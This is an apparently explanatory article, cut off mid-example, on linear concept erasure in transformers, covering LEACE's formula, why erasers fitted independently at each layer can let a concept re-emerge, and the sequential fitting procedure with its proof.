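# Sequential and simultaneous concept scrubbing: why erasers fitted separately at each layer of a transformer can fail together

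## What it means to erase a concept from a transformer's layers

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for removing one chosen piece of information, such as a word's part of speech or a person's gender, from the numbers that a neural network computes internally. Fairness researchers use it to try to keep a system from using a protected attribute. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, remove a concept to see what changes. Concept scrubbing extends erasure from a single place in a network to all of its layers. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced it in *LEACE* (2023) for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They warned that if a researcher fits a separate eraser for each layer of the unedited model and then switches them all on, the concept may survive, because an edit at one layer changes what the later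 layers receive.

### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. The vectors it computes along the way, one for every token at every layer, are its activations.

Each transformer block has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens available to it and uses them to mix information from those tokens. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's existing vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running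 total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

Most modern transformers also normalise a vector before each part reads it, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) notes. In the notation of *Beyond Importance* (2026), block ℓ computes

r̃ₗ = rₗ + Attnₗ(LN₁(rₗ))

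rₗ₊₁ = r̃ₗ + MLPₗ(LN₂(r̃ₗ))

where rₗ is the residual stream on entry and LN is the normalisation. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; RMSNorm, the version in LLaMA, divides by their root mean square and subtracts nothing.

Many accounts of transformers leave out normalisation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) drops it from its equations because, for a fixed input, it is roughly an affine map with a rescaling factor. Normalisation matters for erasure because this factor differs from token to token, so a property that holds on average before the rescaling may not hold after it. One therefore has to state the erasure site, the exact place in the model where an eraser acts. Belrose and colleagues put their erasers at the input of each block, immediately after normalisation. An eraser there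 changes the next component's input but leaves the term rₗ in front of the plus sign unchanged.

### Concept labels and probes

"Concept" has a loose sense in this field, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not it has a human name. For erasure, a concept must be a property whose value is known for every token or input in a sample. That value is the concept label, Z. For part of speech, the labels are "noun", "verb" and so on. In the experiments that scrubbed every layer, Belrose and colleagues had to generate these labels with an automatic tagger because the text corpora had none, so "part of speech" in those results means the tagger's output. In the formulas below, Z is a one-hot vector with one entry for each of the k possible values, containing a 1 at the position of the true value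 and 0 elsewhere.

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict Z from activations, most often by logistic regression. If it succeeds, the activations at that site contain information about Z, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use erasure, which means removing the information and observing the effect on the output.

The relevant probes here are linear, meaning that they compute a score Ax + c from an activation x, where A is a weight matrix and c is a constant. Considering only linear probes is partly justified by how networks seem to work, since interpretability research has repeatedly found features encoded in linear subspaces of the activations. The restriction also makes an exact theory possible.

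### When every linear probe fails

Activations *linearly guard* a concept when, for every convex loss function, including the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression, no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. For part of speech, the best constant guess is the overall frequency of each tag.

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when the mean activation is the same for every class, so one can check it by comparing class means instead of testing every possible probe.

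One direction of the proof assumes that every class has the same mean. For any linear probe Ax + c, replacing the scores within each class by their average cannot increase the expected loss if the loss is convex (Jensen's inequality). The average score for class i is A·E[x | Z=i] + c, which is the same for every class because the means are equal. A constant prediction therefore does at least as well as the probe.

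For the other direction, start from the constant guess that outputs the class frequencies, and ask whether a small change in the weights would lower the cross-entropy. The gradient with respect to the weights for class i is

Pr(Z=i) · (E[x] − E[x | Z=i]).

If the constant guess is already optimal, the gradient is zero, and so the mean of class i equals the overall mean.

That expression is also, up to sign, the covariance between the activation and the i-th entry of the label. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ contains these covariances, with a row for each coordinate of the activation and a column for each class. The class means are therefore equal exactly when Σ_XZ = 0.

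The guarantee covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose two classes are equally large. Every activation in the first is 0, while in the second 90% are −1 and 10% are +9. Both means are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded, and a logistic-regression probe trained to its optimum outputs a constant. A hand-set threshold at −0.5 would still classify 95% of the cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one class above the other. A linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal.

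Erasing a concept now comes down to a condition on a matrix. An affine eraser is a function r(x) = Px + b. The cross-covariance after erasure is

Cov(Px + b, Z) = P Σ_XZ,

so the eraser achieves linear guardedness if and only if P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. The constant b plays no part in this. Since the entries of a one-hot label always sum to 1, the columns of Σ_XZ sum to zero, and at most k − 1 directions have to go. For the 18 part-of-speech tags in one of the experiments in *LEACE* that is 17 directions, out of the 768 dimensions of the model's activations.

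### The LEACE formula

Plenty of matrices satisfy the condition. P = 0 does, and wipes out everything else along with the concept. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine eraser that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_{WΣ} W (x − E[x])

The formula applies from right to left. The eraser first subtracts the mean from x, then multiplies the result by the whitening matrix W = (Σ_XX^{1/2})⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the activations and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse where one exists). In whitened coordinates, the activations vary equally in all directions and no two coordinates correlate. P_{WΣ} then projects orthogonally onto the span of the columns of WΣ_XZ, keeping only the part that covaries with the labels. W⁺ maps that part back to the original coordinates, and subtracting it from x gives the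 scrubbed activation.

With a single numerical label the formula is easier to picture. Σ_XZ is then one vector, σ, and *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives the eraser as

r(x) = x − σ · (σᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ (x − E[x])) / (σᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ σ).

Every activation moves along the same direction σ. How far it moves depends on σᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ (x − E[x]), which is, up to a constant, the least-squares prediction of the label from x.

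Working in whitened coordinates helps whenever features are correlated. An appendix to *LEACE* gives a minimal example. The first coordinate x₁ and the label Z are independent and each equal to +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is x₂ = x₁ + Z. All the information about the label is in x₂. An orthogonal projection deletes x₂ altogether, while LEACE replaces it with the part that can be predicted from x₁.

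| Label | Original activation | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both erasers make the two classes indistinguishable. The mean squared change is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues prove that the LEACE solution is the smallest edit under every norm that comes from an inner product, so the choice among these norms hardly matters. They also used LEACE to erase gender from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, as it processed short biographies. Logistic regression could then no longer predict gender better than chance, while a classifier that predicts the person's profession from the same activations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3% accuracy.

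The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes. It also concerns averages over a whole population, so the concept can still be readable within a subgroup. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset guarded for gender in which gender is still readable among the nurses. In practice, one estimates E[x], Σ_XX and Σ_XZ from a sample, and He and colleagues note that guardedness then holds on that sample but does not automatically extend to unseen data.

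### Older erasers: INLP and SAL

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the activations onto the classifier's nullspace (the directions that don't affect its output). It repeats this with a new classifier on the projected data until no linear classifier it trains can predict the concept. One round is rarely enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) attributes this to INLP's use of a support-vector classifier, whose direction depends mainly on points near the class boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

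Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), uses the cross-covariance Σ_XZ between activations and labels, as LEACE does. It finds the directions in which activations and labels covary most by a singular value decomposition of Σ_XZ, then deletes them with an orthogonal projection P. If it deletes as many directions as the rank of Σ_XZ, then P Σ_XZ = 0 and the concept is linearly guarded. SAL does not adjust for correlations between features, and it would produce the middle column of the table above.

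### Fitting at every layer, and applying

An eraser at one site removes a concept only from what passes through that site. Later layers may rebuild the concept from other information. In the astronomy model, LEACE removed a measure of spatial extent, but within one attention sub-layer the measure was nearly as readable as before. Someone who wants to know how a language model performs without part-of-speech information therefore has reason to erase it at every layer.

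Earlier work erased concepts at only one layer because the available methods removed too many dimensions to be used at several. When Belrose and colleagues compared methods on BERT, twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. According to them, damage on that scale at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish. LEACE made concept scrubbing feasible by removing only 17 dimensions per layer.

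The difference between fitting an eraser and applying it matters once there are many erasers. To fit an eraser, a researcher runs a labelled sample through the model, records the mean and covariance of the activations at the site and their cross-covariance with the labels, and computes P and b from these. To apply it, the model multiplies each new activation by P and adds b. This requires no labels, and P and b stay fixed even if later activations differ from the fitting data. The theorem covers only activations with the same cross-covariance as the fitting data.

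There are two obvious ways to fit the erasers. In *simultaneous fitting*, the researcher fits each layer's eraser independently on clean activations, which come from the unedited model, and then turns all the erasers on together. In *sequential fitting*, the researcher works from the first layer to the last, fitting each eraser on scrubbed activations, which the model computes with the erasers at earlier layers turned on.

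At inference, both procedures run every eraser, at the same sites and in the same form. They differ only in the data used to fit each P and b. Both produce the same eraser at the first site, because nothing upstream has changed the data there, but their erasers can differ from the second site on.

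## How a concept returns when every eraser was correct on its own

An eraser fitted on clean activations prevents every linear probe at its own site from recovering the concept, as long as the rest of the model is unedited. Turning on upstream erasers changes the distribution of activations at that site, which is the reason Belrose and colleagues give for warning about simultaneous fitting. But many changes to a distribution leave an eraser fully effective, so this reason alone doesn't explain when the change does harm.

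The question matters in practice because simultaneous fitting is easier to program. DetoxAI, a public toolkit for debiasing neural networks, has a LEACE routine that loops over the layers a user has chosen. For each layer, it fits an eraser to stored activations and attaches the eraser to the model, without recomputing the activations before the next fit. This makes no difference when there is only one layer, but with several it appears to amount to simultaneous fitting.

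### The failure condition

Take any erasure site after the first. Let X be the activation there in the unedited model, and X̃ the activation at the same place once the upstream erasers are on. Their cross-covariances with the label are Σ = Cov(X, Z) and Σ̃ = Cov(X̃, Z). A clean-fitted eraser r(x) = Px + b satisfies PΣ = 0. In the edited model, however, it acts on X̃, and its output has the cross-covariance

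Cov(PX̃ + b, Z) = PΣ̃.

Linear guardedness holds exactly when PΣ̃ = 0. The eraser was fitted using only Σ, which does not guarantee this condition, so the concept can survive erasure.

Each column of Σ̃ is the difference between a class's mean activation and the overall mean, scaled by the frequency of the class. The matrix P in LEACE sends to zero the vectors in the span of Σ's columns and, if the covariance matrix of the activations is invertible, no others. So the clean-fitted eraser works in the edited model if the new differences of means lie in the span of the old ones. For a concept with two values, this means comparing the direction of the clean cross-covariance σ with that of the scrubbed cross-covariance σ̃. The eraser still works if upstream edits only rescale σ or reverse its sign, because it deletes the whole line through σ. If they turn it away from that line, the concept remains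 linearly readable. If σ̃ is zero, Pσ̃ is also zero, so an out-of-date affine eraser cannot make a concept linearly readable if it wasn't already.

The eraser's other statistics also go out of date, with milder effects. The constant b is computed from the clean mean as (I − P)E[X], but in the edited model it should be (I − P)E[X̃]. The error is the same vector for every token, so it has no covariance with the label and leaks nothing at that site, though the shift can still change what later nonlinear layers compute. The covariance matrix Σ_XX affects how LEACE moves an activation, but when it is invertible it doesn't affect which directions P sends to zero. An outdated Σ_XX therefore makes the edit larger than necessary but does not by itself cause a leak.

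On real data, sampling error can also be expected to make PΣ̃ differ slightly from zero, as it does for a single eraser in an otherwise unedited model. A fair test therefore compares PΣ̃ with PΣ on fresh clean activations.

### An example with four coordinates

Let the concept label Z and another property S be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The activation at layer 1 is (Z, S, ZS, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out normalisation, and each eraser edits the whole vector that continues to the next layer.

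Only coordinate 1 covaries with the label, because S is independent of Z and the covariance of ZS with Z is E[Z²S] = E[S] = 0. The first eraser therefore sets coordinate 1 to zero and leaves (0, S, ZS, 0). No linear probe can predict Z from this vector.

An MLP then adds |x₂ + x₃| − 1 to coordinate 4. It needs only two hidden units, because |u| = max(u, 0) + max(−u, 0). When Z = +1, coordinates 2 and 3 are equal, so their sum is 2 or −2 and the MLP adds 1. When Z = −1, they cancel and the MLP adds −1. The MLP therefore adds Z in both cases. Its output does not depend on coordinate 1, so the first eraser has no effect on what it adds.

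| Stage | Unedited model, then its layer-2 eraser | Both erasers on |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (Z, S, ZS, 0) | (Z, S, ZS, 0) |
| After the first eraser | not applied | (0, S, ZS, 0) |
| Layer 2, after the MLP | (Z, S, ZS, Z) | (0, S, ZS, Z) |
| After the second eraser | (0, S, ZS, 0) | (−Z/2, S, ZS, Z/2) |

The second eraser is fitted on the clean activation (Z, S, ZS, Z), whose cross-covariance with the label is (1, 0, 0, 1). LEACE reduces to an orthogonal projection P that removes the direction (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2. On clean activations, P removes all linear information about the label. In the scrubbed model, the cross-covariance is (0, 0, 0, 1), which P maps to (−½, 0, 0, ½) rather than to zero. After this projection, a linear probe that subtracts coordinate 1 from coordinate 4 recovers Z exactly for every input.

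The second eraser put Z back into coordinate 1, which was 0 when the vector reached it. The projection subtracts half of x₁ + x₄ from both coordinate 1 and coordinate 4. In the unedited model both coordinates equal Z, so the subtraction clears them. In the scrubbed model only coordinate 4 still contains Z, so the projection subtracts Z/2 from each, leaving −Z/2 in coordinate 1 and Z/2 in coordinate 4. An eraser fitted on the scrubbed activations would delete coordinate 4 instead.

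The angle between the clean and the scrubbed direction is 45 degrees. An orthogonal projection multiplies the size of the incoming difference of means by the sine of that angle, here about 0.71. How well a probe can read the label from the remaining difference depends on how much the activations vary along it for other reasons. The example has no such variation, so even a small angle would have left the label perfectly readable.

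The residual stream makes such rotations likely. Suppose a two-valued concept has direction σ at one layer, and the next block writes more of it in direction w. The clean direction at the next layer is then σ + w, and the clean eraser deletes only that direction. If an upstream eraser has already removed σ, the remaining concept signal is whatever the block still writes. The clean eraser fully removes that signal only if it is parallel to σ + w.

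### Nonlinear layers

The MLP in the example could restore Z because the first eraser left the relation between coordinates 2 and 3 unchanged. The two coordinates always agree in one class and always differ in the other, but their means are zero in both. Linear guardedness depends only on the class means, so an eraser can be correct without changing this relation. A later nonlinear layer can then turn the relation into a difference in class means, which a linear probe can detect.

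Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied the same arrangement in classifiers trained on representations after erasure. Their example has four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane, with the same label in opposite quadrants. The pair (S, ZS) has this layout. A linear classifier's scores are a linear function of guarded data, so they are guarded too. But a four-class classifier can identify the quadrant by picking the class with the highest score, and the quadrant determines Z. They prove that this is possible whenever straight boundaries divide the space into regions with a single label each. They also prove that, under a restriction on the family of classifiers, the decisions of a classifier with only two output classes cannot reveal a two-valued concept. The leak thus needs a nonlinear step with enough distinct outcomes,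 which an MLP with thousands of hidden units provides.

Attention, like the MLPs, is nonlinear. An attention weight depends on the product of a query computed from one token and a key computed from the same token or another. If a head's query contains S and its key contains ZS, a token's attention score with itself is S · ZS = Z, so the label influences how much the head copies from each token.

Normalisation can also bring a concept back. Suppose two-dimensional activations are (1, 1) or (1, −1) with equal probability in one class, and (1, 3) or (1, −3) with equal probability in the other. Both classes have the mean (1, 0), so no linear probe can distinguish them. RMSNorm divides each activation by its root mean square, which is 1 in the first class and √5 in the second. The first coordinate becomes 1 in the first class and about 0.45 in the second, so a linear probe can separate them without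 error. An eraser placed after the normalisation, where Belrose and colleagues put theirs, avoids this problem at its own site.

Real models contain leftover structure of this kind. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied LEACE to the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, for three concepts: gender, sycophancy, and whether a response was safe. They then trained a small nonlinear network to predict the concept from the erased activations. Averaged over the 39 combinations of model and concept, the network was about 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class. It fell to within half a point of that baseline in only five combinations. A further linear step, which removes the directions where the two classes differ most in covariance, roughly halved this advantage to 9 points. Much of what LEACE left behind was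 therefore of the kind in the four-coordinate example, where the classes have equal means and unequal covariances. In that example, the extra step would delete coordinates 2 and 3 entirely, which would also remove the unrelated property S.

These figures measure how well a network can recover the concept when it is trained to look for it. The later layers of a language model were trained to predict text, and their weights are fixed, so they may not use most of the structure that erasure leaves behind. The results of Avitan and colleagues therefore make it plausible that a concept can return nonlinearly, but they don't measure how often this happens.

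*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that a downstream model may infer a guarded concept indirectly from other information the eraser has preserved, especially when the concept is correlated with the task. The leftover information therefore also need not lie in an obscure interaction between coordinates. Part of speech is an obvious candidate for this kind of inference, because a word's identity largely determines its tag and a language model can hardly work without information about word identity.

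### Attention between tokens

A concept can return through a linear layer if the information comes from another token. Elhage and colleagues show that, for fixed attention weights, an attention head is a linear map that reads from one token's residual stream and writes to another's. Linear guardedness does not rule out this route, because the eraser's guarantee covers only the relation between each activation and its own token's label, not the labels of neighbouring tokens.

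Suppose every text consists of two tokens, whose labels Z₁ and Z₂ are independent fair coins. The first word also determines what kind of word must follow, so the model stores Z₂ there in advance. The activations are

(Z₁, Z₂, 0) at the first token and (Z₂, 0, 0) at the second.

To fit the eraser, a researcher pools both tokens and pairs each activation with its own label. Coordinate 2 is nonzero only at the first token, where it is independent of Z₁, so it does not covary with the label. The eraser deletes coordinate 1 and leaves (0, Z₂, 0) and (0, 0, 0). An attention head then attends to the first token from both positions and copies that token's coordinate 2 into coordinate 3. The second token becomes (0, 0, Z₂), so its label is linearly readable again.

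The clean-fitted eraser at the next layer does not help. In the unedited model, the activations there are (Z₁, Z₂, Z₂) and (Z₂, 0, Z₂). Coordinate 1 predicts each token's own label perfectly, so LEACE moves every activation by an amount proportional to coordinate 1. In the scrubbed model, coordinate 1 is zero everywhere, so the eraser changes nothing. The out-of-date eraser in the four-coordinate example did move activations, but by the wrong amount.

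A lemma in *Spectral Principal Paths* (2025) gives the general formula for a concept that belongs to the whole input. Let v be the direction of the concept and αᵢ its strength at token i. After the first attention layer, the difference of means at the last token N is

2(α_N I + W_V Σᵢ A_{N,i} αᵢ) v,

where A_{N,i} is the attention weight from token N to token i, W_V is the matrix the head applies to what it reads, and Σᵢ here denotes an ordinary sum over tokens. The lemma describes how attention gathers a signal, with no eraser involved, but it can be read the other way. Removing the concept from the last token alone sets α_N to zero and leaves the contributions of all the other tokens in place.

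If the eraser removed v at every token, the whole expression would vanish, so the attention route requires other tokens to keep the information in a form the eraser missed. In the two-token case, that information was a neighbour's label. Pooling can also hide a label that all tokens share. If the activation is +Zv at odd positions and −Zv at even ones, the pooled covariance with Z is zero and the eraser does nothing. A head that attends only to odd positions then copies Zv to every token.

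There is reason to expect real models to store some information this way, though how often they do is an empirical question. Elhage and colleagues believe that models often use subspaces of the residual stream to store information about tokens other than the current one. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how attention heads can retrieve information that a much earlier layer wrote at a different token. Erasing the neighbours' labels from each token as well would block part of this route, but it would remove up to k − 1 more directions per neighbour.

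### Paths around the eraser

An eraser at the normalised input of a block leaves the residual stream unchanged. The concept therefore reaches the next eraser through that stream, without having to be rebuilt.

Simultaneous fitting can fail here even with a single token and linear blocks. Suppose the stream starts as (Z, 0) and block 1 copies the first coordinate of its input into the second coordinate of the stream. In the unedited model, the stream after block 1 is (Z, Z), so the clean eraser for block 2 removes the direction (1, 1)/√2. With the first eraser on, block 1 receives (0, 0) and writes nothing, so the stream stays at (Z, 0). The clean eraser then maps it to (Z/2, −Z/2), which block 2 reads.

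The problem is worse when a block normally deletes the concept. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and attention heads manage memory by reading information from the stream and writing out its negative. Suppose block 1 does this with Z. In the unedited model, Z is gone from the stream by the time block 2 reads it, so the clean eraser for block 2 has nothing to remove and leaves its input unchanged. When the eraser at block 1 is switched on, block 1 no longer receives Z and so doesn't cancel it. Z stays in the stream, and block 2 reads it in full.

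An eraser's position within a block matters for the same reason. When attention and the MLP each normalise the stream, an eraser on the attention input alone leaves the MLP's input unedited. Erasers at block inputs also miss the final stream, which the model turns into word predictions after the last block. Whatever the original token embedding contributed to that stream remains unless the researcher adds one more eraser there.

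Editing the stream directly closes this bypass, because everything that reaches the next layer then passes through the eraser. The concept can still return through the nonlinear and cross-token routes.

### Re-emergence as proof that information remained

It may seem odd that a model could recover a concept after a correct eraser has removed it. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, settles what must have happened. Let E stand for everything that continues past an erasure site: the edited activations of all tokens, together with anything that bypasses the eraser. For given weights, every later activation is some function g(E). The inequality states that

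I(g(E); Z) ≤ I(E; Z),

where I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when two quantities are statistically independent. Processing can lose information about Z or preserve it, but never add any. If E were independent of the label, every later activation and every output would be independent of it too. So if a probe at a later layer predicts Z better than chance on unseen data, E still contained information about Z. The erasure was incomplete, however well it did on linear tests.

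Later erasers also cannot add information about Z that the activations lack. Fitting them required labels, but at inference they are fixed functions of the activations. In the four-coordinate example, the second eraser put Z into coordinate 1 by taking it from coordinate 4. The vector after the first eraser, (0, S, ZS, 0), still determined Z completely, since S · ZS = Z, so the first eraser had removed no information about Z.

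The inequality can fail when "information" means what a linear probe can extract, because a later layer can do computation that the probe could not. Ravfogel and colleagues note in their work on log-linear guardedness that it does not generally hold for a restricted family of predictors. In the four-coordinate example, a logistic-regression probe trained to its optimum outputs a constant guess before the MLP and predicts Z without error after it. In motivating their method, Belrose and colleagues argue that a model cannot use a concept if no predictor in some family can beat a constant guess, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear predictors are less expressive than a deep transformer.

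In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased part of speech at one layer of BERT, but new probes could read it at later layers. The information must therefore have passed the edited layer, though the inequality does not identify how. BERT's special tokens, which they left unedited, are one possible route. A successful probe also does not show that the model represents the concept as such, because, as Elazar and colleagues caution, a probe can rely on any feature that correlates with the label.

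An eraser that made E fully independent of Z would prevent the concept from re-emerging by any route. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) aims for this independence and proves that, in an ideal case, an erased representation can achieve it while keeping all the information unrelated to the concept. Outside that case, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) find in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that protecting against nonlinear predictors makes the representation less useful for other tasks. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that such protection is intractable in general without damage to the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They point out that in the worst case the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

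### When simultaneous fitting works

Simultaneous fitting removes all linearly readable traces of the concept whenever PΣ̃ = 0 at every site, which happens in some identifiable cases.

Separately fitted erasers do not let the concept return if the model's layers are affine and treat each token separately, and if each eraser edits the whole activation passed to later layers. The first eraser brings the cross-covariance between activations and concept labels to zero. A layer that computes Ax + c from its input then has cross-covariance A · 0 = 0, and so does every layer after it. The later erasers, though fitted on the unedited model's activations, have nothing left to remove and cannot reintroduce the concept. Attention with fixed weights also keeps the cross-covariance at zero, provided that no token's activation covaries with another token's label. Real transformers break these assumptions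 at every block, though they may approximately satisfy them across a few layers.

Simultaneous fitting also works if the concept returns only in directions that the clean erasers delete. In the four-coordinate example, if the MLP adds Z to coordinate 1 instead of coordinate 4, the clean activation at layer 2 is (2Z, S, ZS, 0) and the scrubbed one is (Z, S, ZS, 0). In both, the concept lies along coordinate 1, so the clean eraser removes it. A model that kept part of speech in one fixed subspace from the first layer to the last would behave like this. Finding out how close actual models come to this requires measuring scrubbed activations.

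A researcher can try collecting the concept directions from all layers into one subspace and deleting that subspace at every layer. In the original example, the directions are (1, 0, 0, 0) at layer 1 and (1, 0, 0, 1) at layer 2. Together they span coordinates 1 and 4, and deleting both coordinates at both layers leaves no linear trace of Z.

Erasing a shared subspace can still fail if the subspace contains only concept directions found in the unedited model, because scrubbing can create new ones. Suppose the MLP adds |x₂ + x₃| − 1 − x₁ to coordinate 4. In the unedited model this equals Z − Z = 0, so coordinate 4 stays empty and coordinate 1 is the only concept direction at either layer. With coordinate 1 erased upstream, the MLP adds Z − 0 = Z to coordinate 4, which lies outside the subspace. The shared subspace must also cover the directions that occur in the scrubbed model, and finding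 them requires running that model.

A shared subspace can also be large, with up to L(k − 1) dimensions for k classes and L layers. With 18 part-of-speech tags and the 12 layers of BERT base, that is up to 204 of 768 dimensions removed at every layer, where LEACE removes 17. Overlap between the layers would lower this number, but without much overlap the method risks the kind of damage that limited INLP to a single layer.

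## The sequential procedure and what it guarantees

Sequential fitting removes the mismatch between the activations used to fit an eraser and those it later edits. Belrose and colleagues proposed it because erasers fitted independently on the clean model "may fail to fully erase the target concept".

### Algorithm 1, line by line

The procedure, Algorithm 1 in *LEACE*, takes a model with layers f₁ to f_ℓ, a sample of tokens and a concept label for each token.

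1. Embed the tokens. The resulting vectors, H₁, are the activations that enter layer 1.
2. Create an empty list for the erasers.
3. At layer l, fit P and b with the LEACE formula on the current activations Hₗ and the labels.
4. Add (P, b) to the list.
5. Scrub the activations: replace Hₗ with P(Hₗ − μ) + μ, where μ is the mean of Hₗ.
6. Run the layer on the scrubbed activations to get Hₗ₊₁ = fₗ(Hₗ), then go back to step 3 for the next layer.

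After the last layer, the algorithm returns the list. Step 5 applies the eraser from step 3, since b = (I − P)μ. Without step 5, the loop would be simultaneous fitting, because every Hₗ would be computed with no erasers applied at earlier layers.

Taken literally, step 5 overwrites everything that enters the layer, including what the residual connection carries forward. In their language-model experiments, Belrose and colleagues placed the erasers just after each block's normalisation, which leaves the residual stream itself unedited. The researcher still fits the erasers in the same order, running the model with the earlier erasers on, normalising the stream, and fitting the next eraser on the result.

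### The four-coordinate example, repaired

In the example from the previous section, the first eraser leaves (0, S, ZS, 0), and the MLP then writes Z into coordinate 4. A simultaneous fit bases the second eraser on the clean vector (Z, S, ZS, Z). A sequential fit bases it on (0, S, ZS, Z), where only coordinate 4 covaries with the label. These coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE deletes only coordinate 4.

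| | Simultaneous fitting | Sequential fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Vector reaching the second eraser | (0, S, ZS, Z) | (0, S, ZS, Z) |
| Direction the second eraser removes | (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Vector after the second eraser | (−Z/2, S, ZS, Z/2) | (0, S, ZS, 0) |
| Best linear probe for Z | always correct | constant guess |

Sequential fitting also fixes the failures caused by the residual stream. If block 1 would normally copy Z into a second coordinate but its eraser prevents this, the stream reaches block 2 as (Z, 0), and a sequentially fitted eraser deletes the first coordinate, the only one that contains Z. If block 1 would normally cancel Z but its eraser prevents this, Z remains in the data used to fit the second eraser, which then removes it.

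### Proof by induction

The general claim is that, on the fitting sample with all ℓ erasers on, the output of every eraser has zero cross-covariance with the labels. Let H̃ₗ be the activations at site l on that sample when erasers 1 to l − 1 are on, and let Σ̂ₗ be the cross-covariance of H̃ₗ with the labels.

Nothing lies upstream of the first site, so H̃₁ is the clean activation there, and LEACE chooses P₁ such that P₁Σ̂₁ = 0.

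Suppose the claim holds for the first l − 1 erasers. The algorithm computes H̃ₗ with exactly these erasers on, then fits Pₗ such that PₗΣ̂ₗ = 0. Switching on eraser l changes only what the model computes after site l, so the outputs of the earlier erasers don't change. The claim therefore holds for the first l erasers, and by induction for all ℓ.

The argument depends on computation running in one direction, as it does when a transformer processes a fixed text, because no block's input depends on a later block. The model must also behave the same way in use as during fitting, so random elements such as dropout must be turned off.

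The proof's step from one site to the next requires only that the earlier erasers stay fixed, not that they worked. A researcher can therefore skip layers, or use any other eraser that achieves linear guardedness on its fitting data. Belrose and colleagues also ran the procedure with SAL, and the same proof applies.

On new text from the same distribution the cross-covariance is close to zero rather than exactly zero. Write Σₗ for its true value just before eraser l in the scrubbed model. Since PₗΣ̂ₗ = 0, what remains after the eraser is

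PₗΣₗ = Pₗ(Σₗ − Σ̂ₗ),

which is the sampling error at that site, multiplied by Pₗ. Mistakes by upstream erasers don't pile up here, because they affect Σₗ and Σ̂ₗ alike. More data shrinks the remainder towards zero. With simultaneous fitting, by contrast, the leak PΣ̃ stays however large the sample is.

By a rough calculation, the best linear probe could still explain about d/n of the label's variance, given a two-valued label, n independent tokens and activations with d dimensions. Belrose and colleagues fitted on 2²² tokens (about 4.2 million), so with 4,096 dimensions the share is about 0.1%. The real figure is probably higher, because tokens from the same text are not independent. Algorithm 1 also reuses one sample at every layer, so the earlier erasers are partly tuned to that sample's peculiarities. Drawing fresh text for each layer would avoid this, but would require running the new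 text through all the earlier layers.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers only the output of each eraser. In the repaired example, Z is fully readable in coordinate 4 after the MLP writes it and before the second eraser deletes it. Any component that reads the vector at that point can use the concept, such as the MLP of a block that has an eraser only before attention.

Algorithm 1 computes H_{ℓ+1} in its final pass but fits no eraser on it, so the model's output comes after the last eraser. If the second layer of the example has an MLP like the first one's, it turns (0, S, ZS, 0) back into (0, S, ZS, Z), and the word predictions can depend on Z. One more eraser after the final normalisation would remove any correlation between the label and each candidate word's score, provided the scores are a linear function of the normalised vector. The word with the highest score could still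 depend on the label, for the reason Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell gave for classifiers with several output classes.

Nonlinear probes are also outside the guarantee: even after the repair, Z is still the product of coordinates 2 and 3.

Labels of other tokens can survive as well. In the two-token example of the previous section, the first token stores its neighbour's label Z₂, and an attention head copies it into coordinate 3 at both positions. The vectors that reach the second eraser are

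(0, Z₂, Z₂) at the first token and (0, 0, Z₂) at the second.

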